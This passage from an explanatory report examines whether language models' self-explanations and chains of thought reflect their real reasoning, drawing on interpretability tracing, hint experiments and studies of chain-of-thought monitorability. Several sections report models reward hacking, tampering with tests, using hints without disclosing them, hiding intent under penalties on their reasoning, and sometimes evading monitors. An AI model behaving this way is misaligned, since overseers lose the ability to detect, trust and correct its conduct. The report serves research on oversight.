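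Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training gradually adjusted its internal numbers, so its explanation did not have to match its method. In draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority rejects self-explanations for similar reasons.

The contrast depends on the tracing being right. A neuron, one of the small units that make up the model's layers, usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity means little to a person. The method gets around this in four steps:

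1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million units of which only a few are active at a time. They call these units features. They are patterns inside the model, unlike the inputs that feature weights describe.
2. They label a feature by looking at what activates it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity. One responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.
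3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features, and the answer itself, up or down. They then discard the features with little influence.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the traced routes predict.

The last step provides most of the evidence because it is the only one that tests Claude itself rather than the replacement model. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing indicated an intermediate step representing Texas. They replaced the Texas features with features for California, and Claude answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

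The explanation of the sum passed a similar test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both times only the last digit changed, as expected if separate routes produce the two digits. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could find by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

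Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave the schoolbook explanation, and found the same features behind it. The different wording had therefore not made the model switch to carrying.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

Anyone who can run a model can test one type of self-explanation without tracing the model's internals, which few people can do. They ask the model what change to the input would have led to a different answer, make that change, and give the model the new version in a fresh conversation. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was false.

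Mayne and colleagues did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models had to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case contained only two to four facts, so the researchers could run every possible case. The income task had 1,920, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's answer changed, and the smallest edit to each case that would change it.

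When asked only for an edit that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. The edits o3 proposed always worked, but on the house task they overshot by an average of 42% of the full range of possible houses. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

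The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would reverse the answer. The models now changed too little, and on the income task the share of edits that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. On average across all tasks, the models found the smallest possible edit in 15% of cases, up from 3% without the instruction.

A lender that relied on such a model might tell the applicant who spends 45% of her income on debt that she would have got the loan if she had no debts and had been in her job for thirty years. This would be true but useless to her. If she asked for the smallest change that would have qualified her, the lender might tell her to spend 43% instead, and then refuse her again when she reached 43%.

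Mayne and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the models' failures. To check whether the models' answers were too erratic for any edit to be reliable, they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had failed, 91% failed under every wording. They also tested whether o3 could work out which of several cases was closest to the original, and it did so in all 1,000 trials.

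The more likely cause appeared in the reasoning text of a DeepSeek model. In the 30 samples the researchers read, the text compared candidate edits carefully but contained no attempt to predict the model's own answers. It described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. When the researchers instructed the model to predict its own answers, the share of working edits on the house task rose only from 21% to 23%.

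A larger test, using text, found better results, at least for bigger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification of the text would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edits mostly stayed close to the original text. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

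The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Almost any reader could guess, without knowing anything about the model, that replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review will reverse its classification, but finding the age at which a particular model starts to predict a higher income requires knowledge of that model. Success on the reviews is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, although it shows that larger models can identify words their classifications depend on.

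Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key reason for their classification before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the classification less reliably. The instruction made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so a company that chose its prompts by asking customers which explanations they preferred might well end up with less faithful ones.

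### Predicting the model's other answers

Most self-explanations state reasons rather than propose an edit, and a reader who believes those reasons will form expectations about similar cases. If a model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, the reader will expect a similar applicant with smaller debts to have a better chance. Researchers can measure whether an explanation improves simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour.

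Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second, similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two recorded facts.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses what the tested model will answer for the second patient.
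4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The tested model answers for the second patient, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The score, called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, and NSG is 0.3, or 30%. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they misled the predictor.

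The researchers tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped most on diabetes cases (43%) and least on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit (6%). Larger models did better only up to a modest size, and the commercial families showed no clear trend.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

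Misleading explanations of income predictions were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation than when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations mislead mostly because models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, and that concealing social bias plays little part. The hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found are compatible with this, since they changed only a few decisions in a hundred and would hardly affect such an average.

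An explanation can help a predictor without containing any information specific to the model. For example, it might just remind the predictor which symptoms matter in heart disease. To test for this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
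|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, models' own explanations were better than those of an outside model, even a stronger one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning the models wrote before answering, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

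The table also shows that little of the benefit depends on self-knowledge. An outsider's explanations produced 88% to 95% of the improvement that the model's own explanations did. The remainder does not prove that a model observes its own computation. If training left a model with an unusually strong association between chest pain and heart disease, it will probably both weigh chest pain heavily and mention it in its explanation. That explanation would be more accurate than an outsider's, even though the model had not inspected its own computation.

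These results are averages over cases where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead. They are weak evidence about a shopping assistant whose training rewarded it for recommending expensive kettles, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues leave open whether faithfulness in harmless settings carries over to such systems.

### Whether these are the right tests

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. These tests usually change the input and check whether the output changes, assuming that a changed answer reveals a changed reason. But a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or when a comma is removed. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so that it still classifies a film review as positive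 after every word of praise has been deleted. Artificial inputs can also provoke refusals or contain patterns that the model exploits. Even asking for an explanation may change the answer.

Researchers measured some of this in the better experiments. For two of the models in the NSG study, they calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78% for one and 91% for the other. The real explanations scored about 35% for both, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall. They also drew their second cases from real records instead of inventing them. The objections are more damaging to tests that delete a few words and run the model once. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention simulatability only in a footnote, where they set it aside as dependent on faithfulness and plausibility, without arguing against it separately.

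Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether a self-explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps someone make a better decision. A doctor could treat the model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis, and judge them by the evidence regardless of how the model arrived at them. This is sensible when the reader can assess the answer independently, but a borrower who was refused a loan wants to know why the lender's system refused her. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present actionability as an addition to faithfulness.

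### Planting a thought and asking about it

One reason given for doubting self-explanations is that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its output. Experiments on introspection, the ability to report on one's own internal states, suggest that this claim is too strong. Introspection is hard to study because nobody knows what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this problem by planting a known internal state in a model and asking the model about it.

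To plant the concept "bread", a researcher records the lists of numbers that one layer produces while the model processes text about bread, subtracts the lists for neutral text, and adds the difference while the model is working on something else:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list at one layer, v is the difference that represents bread, and α sets the strength of the edit. The conversation never mentions bread, so a model that reports it must be responding to its internal state. Lindsey found that models could, in some circumstances, notice a planted concept and name it correctly. Karvonen and Marks used a related edit to remove information about race.

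Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything, in 30 trials of one and 50 of the other. With an injection, how often the models reported one depended on the layer, with rates of up to 54% of coherent replies for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of coherent replies.

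When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. The correct guesses may also involve little introspection, because injecting the numbers for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, it named the right concept much less often.

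Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably tell what it was, and then fill in the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people inventing reasons for their choices. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, present evidence that models do pick up the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the study's design does not distinguish between a model recognising a concept and being pushed towards the word for it.

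The detection is also unreliable. At many layers, the models were as likely to report that the researchers had injected a thought into another model as into themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The researchers still believe the effect is real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

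A model's middle layers may also hold information that its answer leaves out. When a model denied detecting an injection, the researchers used its middle layers to estimate how strongly it leaned towards "yes" over "no". The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the last layers before the reply.

A borrower who has been refused a loan needs to know what affected the decision. An accurate report that something unusual affected her case would give her grounds to ask for a review, but she could not use the answer "apple" to correct her file.

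In other experiments, researchers ask a model about its behaviour instead of a planted state. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise it, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model could, even after they trained the second on a record of the first's behaviour. The second model had all the outside evidence, so the first must have drawn on something else. This result fits the small advantage of self-explanations in the NSG study. However, Song and colleagues found that some smaller models could not introspect about their own knowledge of language.

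### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training does not reward accurate self-reports, developers could add training that does. Several teams have trained models to report internal states, and Lederman and Mahowald cite this work as evidence that it can be done. Models have some ability to describe themselves even without such training. After Betley and colleagues trained models only to make risky choices, the models could also describe themselves as inclined to take risks.

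The main obstacle is finding correct reports to train on. A developer who has taught a model to weigh debt twice as heavily as income knows what an accurate report would contain and can reward it. But when a model has learned to make a decision from billions of pages of text, nobody knows which report would be correct. If the developer rewards reports that graders find convincing, the model will learn to produce convincing reports, which may be inaccurate.

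Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest using NSG as the reward, since it requires only the model's answers to similar cases. A model could earn that reward by describing its decisions better or by deciding more consistently with the reasons it gives, and either would help a borrower. But the reward would cover only the kinds of cases the developer thought to include. Neither the researchers' paper nor the work it cites shows that the improvement would extend to a model that conceals its reasons.

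### Checking a stated reason against the internals

Reading a model's internal features can confirm a stated reason as well as refute one. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with upper abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. The prompt had not mentioned preeclampsia, but tracing the model's computation showed that features for it led to the answer, so the explanation was faithful on the point that mattered most to the doctor. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked instead about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

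The method can also detect an aim that a model does not mention. The team examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the automated graders used in training. One flaw was that the graders favored answers urging people to call the emergency services whenever the law came up. When asked to list top law schools, the model also gave that advice in 42% of samples. Suppressing the features linked to the graders' flaws cut this to 6%. Those features were active in every conversation the researchers examined, whatever the subject.

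In that case the researchers already knew what to look for. An auditor who did not would have a much harder search, and might still misjudge what she found. The same model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, even for soup, but most of this tendency came from ordinary cooking features that had no visible connection to the graders.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even a successful reading leaves out a good deal:

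- The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 22%, where 0% would be a perfect copy, and nobody can interpret the part it misses.
- The method takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each step. It does not explain why the model drew on those words and passed over others.
- Each tracing covers one fragment of output. "95" needs a single tracing, whereas a refusal letter of 300 words would need hundreds.
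- Researchers drop the weaker influences and group the remaining features by hand, so the diagram they publish reflects their own judgement.

The last of these is hard to avoid, because Lindsey and colleagues found that accurately explaining even a simple answer seemed to require an overwhelmingly large network of causes. A reading that shows the model used its stated reason is therefore better evidence than one that fails to find a hidden reason. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, since their methods could easily have missed a problem.

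Such a reading requires access to the model's internals, which most banks that rent a commercial model don't have, and neither do their customers. Interpreting the results also takes expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose using language models to translate the technical findings into plain language, with a separate check on the translation because a model may leave out causes or invent them. A borrower who received such a letter would be trusting both the developer's reading and a model-generated translation of it.

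## Reasoning that a language model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in words that a non-specialist could follow. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. At first, users got it by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write it because developers trained them to. In that training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores its final answers, and software adjusts the model to make reasoning that led to high scores more likely.

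A chain of thought seems to be better evidence of why a model gave an answer than a reason given afterwards, because the model writes it before its answer. Each fragment of text the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning written before a model refuses a loan could have caused the refusal. If the bank asks for a reason only after the refusal, the model's reply comes too late to have caused it.

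The model need not have used the reasoning it wrote to reach its decision. The application is still in its input, including the applicant's name, college and religion, and the model can base a refusal directly on those details, whatever reasoning it has written.

### A story and a working memory

Suppose an applicant lists eleven monthly debt payments, and the model has to compare their total with her income. The model's network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing each fragment of text. To add eleven numbers reliably, the model uses the text as working memory, writing running totals and reading them back. If someone changed one of those totals, the final answer would probably change too.

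The same chain of thought might include the sentence "The applicant's religion plays no part in this decision." The model can reach its answer without that sentence and could write it whether or not it was true, so it deserves no more trust than a reason given after the answer.

Many researchers treat a model's whole chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes that assumption, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

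### Reordered options and shortened reasoning

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the best-known early test. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice questions as examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). They then asked a new question and had the model reason before answering. The models tended to choose (A) and justified it in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. Across 13 kinds of task, these cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

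Turpin and colleagues also asked models ambiguous questions about two people, where a social stereotype pointed to one of them. They added weak evidence about each person, then swapped the evidence between the two. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer after the swap. Often the models picked the stereotyped person both times, and their reasoning cited whichever piece of evidence supported that choice without mentioning the stereotype.

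The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of the simplest possible account, in which the question shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer. The results contradict that account, but they don't show how much the reasoning contributes to the answer, because Turpin and colleagues changed the question and not the reasoning.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning in four ways. They cut it short and asked for an answer at once, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

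How often the reasoning changed the answer depended heavily on the task. It did so more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, where the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to write. Replacing the reasoning with filler did not improve the answers, and rewording it did little harm. The benefit therefore came from the content of the reasoning rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on the reasoning.

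### Six kinds of hint

Those were older models, which nobody had trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, repeated the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions:

- The user suggests an answer, or says that a Stanford professor favours it.
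- An earlier turn in the conversation shows the model already giving that answer.
- A small square marks the correct option in the example questions and the hinted option in the real one.
- Data tags attached to the question include an answer.
- A piece of code that supposedly grades the question accepts only one option.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, and gives the answer.

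Some hints were right and some were wrong. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, they inferred that it had used the hint, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned it.

A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some switches would have happened without the hint. Chen and colleagues estimated how many by counting switches to options that the hint had not named. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two other new options 10 times. That is about 5 chance switches for each of those two options, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 5 cases, the corrected disclosure rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%.

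This correction assumes that accidental switches spread evenly over the options. But a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint, and if the hint was correct, that looks like undisclosed use of it. The disclosure rates for correct hints are therefore probably somewhat too low, but the overall picture is clear enough. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

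| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average disclosure over all kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Disclosure for prompts such as the one about unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |
| Relative fall in disclosure on the harder of two question sets | 44% | 32% |

The falls in the last row are relative, so a fall of 44% would take a rate of 30% on the easier questions to about 17% on the harder ones. The harder questions were graduate-level science, and the easier ones covered a broad range of school and university subjects.

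Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so saving space does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues thought a model that depended more on its reasoning might disclose more. They further trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on one question set and 41% on the other, then levelled off at rates of 28% and 20% despite much more training.

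Anthropic researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints in the prompts pointed to. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In one medical question, about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish. Elsewhere the reasoning favoured the correct option and then switched to the rewarded one with no justification. A careful reader might notice such a switch without knowing about the hint.

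The researchers acknowledged that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are artificial and that they had tested models from only two companies. They also thought the tasks might have been too easy to require written reasoning, which turned out to be the most important limitation.

### Hints that take some working out

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that hints such as "The answer is (A)" are a poor test of whether reading a model's reasoning would reveal a plan for something like sabotage. A model needs no working memory to use such a hint. METR argued that the worst things a model might do, such as planning sabotage, are complicated enough that the model would probably have to write some of the plan down.

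METR first reproduced the earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then changed the test so that some of the clues required written reasoning:

1. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a model could hardly guess them. It kept the problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts.
2. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of them, two colleagues discuss a puzzle by email. A donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer to the problem is 4 more than the original length, so 15.
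3. It measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything first. If the model put a probability of 1% or less on the clue's answer, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.
4. It gave the problems and clues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. A correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required it to acknowledge the clue, which the models did not do reliably even when the clue was complex. The relaxed standard also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it credits a made-up dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one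 because it shows the arithmetic the model needed to do.

METR examined 21,272 answers involving clues that required written reasoning and found only three where the text plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and those three may have been labelling errors.

METR also tested whether a reader who had not seen the clue could tell that there was one. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and o3 detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases in which a model had not. Even when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often failed to mention it, o3 detected 99% of the cases in which a model had used it.

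This answers the objection for behaviour that a model cannot carry out without writing out its reasoning, and shows that leaving out the cause does not always hide it. But the detector had an advantage that a loan officer would lack, because the problems were too hard for the models and a right answer without a real solution was therefore suspicious. A refused loan application nearly always contains some respectable reason for refusal. A model could take an applicant's religion into account without any written steps, and if religion tipped the decision, a paragraph about her debts would still look like a complete explanation. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion when religion had reversed its decision, and nothing in METR's results suggests that a reader would have detected religion's influence.

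METR's test was also artificial, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues and METR used an unnatural prompt to push the models to follow them. METR acknowledged that this might have made the models mention the clues more often. False alarms would also matter in practice. If 10 in 10,000 decisions used a hidden clue, a detector with METR's error rates would flag about 390 decisions, including about 380 that used no hidden clue.

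*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint experiments on different grounds. It argues that an explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a network's computation to translate cleanly into a step-by-step narrative. That is fair for minor influences, but the researchers counted only cases where adding the hint had changed the answer. An explanation that omits a factor that changed the decision lacks the information a refused borrower most needs.

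### Measuring what a reader can detect

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly studied monitorability, which is how well a reader of a chain of thought can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. This is a narrower question than whether the chain of thought is faithful. The reader is usually another language model, because people could not read that much text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that flags suspicious reasoning so that a developer can block the response or examine it more closely, but warns that such monitoring is not a complete safeguard.

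Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model rates both. Several leading models scored high on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. In the loan case, however, a complete argument from the applicant's debts to refusal would score well on coverage even if the model had refused because of the applicant's religion.

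OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead compares the monitor's judgement with facts that the researchers already know. Its 13 evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: a problem has only a few possible solutions, for example because it requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
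- Outcome: the researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches all the real cases but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations so that other developers can report comparable figures.

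OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on one task about telling users what they want to hear. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce average monitorability in two large training runs, but this is weak evidence about larger runs.

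A larger model does more computation for each fragment of text it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could be about as capable as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and easier to monitor. The smaller model would cost more to run, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. A bank that had to account for its decisions might think the tax worth paying.

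Detection also improved when the researchers asked a model whether it had used the hint and gave the monitor the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less. OpenAI's explanation is that models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in the reasoning that came before.

### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

A developer can try to train away troubling thoughts in a model's reasoning by having the automated grader score the reasoning as well as the answer. This can remove the evidence of troubling behaviour without stopping the behaviour.

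Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and gives it 1 point whenever a program passes its tests. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time, so it earns 0.2 points on average. If the model tampers with the tests, the program always passes. The developer now deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions tampering, so tampering earns 0 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model moves towards tampering without mentioning it.

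In March 2025, OpenAI reported that strong penalties on models' reasoning could teach them to hide their intent while they continued to misbehave. Before any such penalty, the models often stated their intentions plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking in programming tasks when it read this reasoning, and that it did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

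Rewarding a model for attractive reasoning before it answers has the same effect as rewarding it for attractive reasons afterwards. If a lender's graders preferred reasoning about debts and income, a model would learn to write about debts and income, regardless of what its decision was based on.

OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The grader is supposed to see the answer but not the reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. But OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of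 accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had occurred, unnoticed, in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

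Training can also change the reasoning when no grader reads it. OpenAI's 2025 study lists several ways this might happen. Limits on time or length reward a model for writing less. A model may also reach well-scored answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to lead to badly scored ones. In the loan case, a model rewarded for never citing religion in its decision letters might come to leave religion out of its reasoning too.

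### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model's safety, calls it a substantial decrease from GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less reasoning than its predecessor at the same effort setting, and more often wrote none or almost none. When the researchers compared chains of thought of similar, longer length, the gap largely closed on several tests but not on two others. One of those two involves patients' opinions in health questions. The researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues had found the same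 pattern three years earlier. Yet Astra's final answers on the health test acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did.

On impossible programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write explicitly in its reasoning that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. Astra's wording made its reasoning harder to monitor, though OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate obfuscation.

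The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It measured a problem's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra did as well on problems that would take about 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

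If the figure is even roughly right, METR's results are less reassuring. METR showed that models reveal their reasoning when they have to write it out to solve a problem, but Astra can solve much harder problems than earlier models could without writing out its reasoning. Astra might be able to use a clue without writing out the steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed to write in 2025. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessor's and had more phrases of unclear meaning, though people could generally still understand it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but it did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

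OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant grading of its reasoning. If so, hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one cause of decline but is not enough to prevent decline. The company says that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the trend and exploring alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal activity.

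OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed the model respecting security and safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That drop may partly reflect less revealing reasoning, which can lead a monitor to raise fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI's monitors reduce this problem by also checking the model's actions. A later update to the system card says that readers should consider the limits of monitoring when weighing the results.

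Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing the next fragment of text. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

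A lender that uses a commercial model often cannot read the model's full reasoning, because many developers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long tasks. A summary may also leave out a line that an auditor needs, and a clerk who has only the summary cannot tell that anything was omitted.

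## What explanations do to the people who read them

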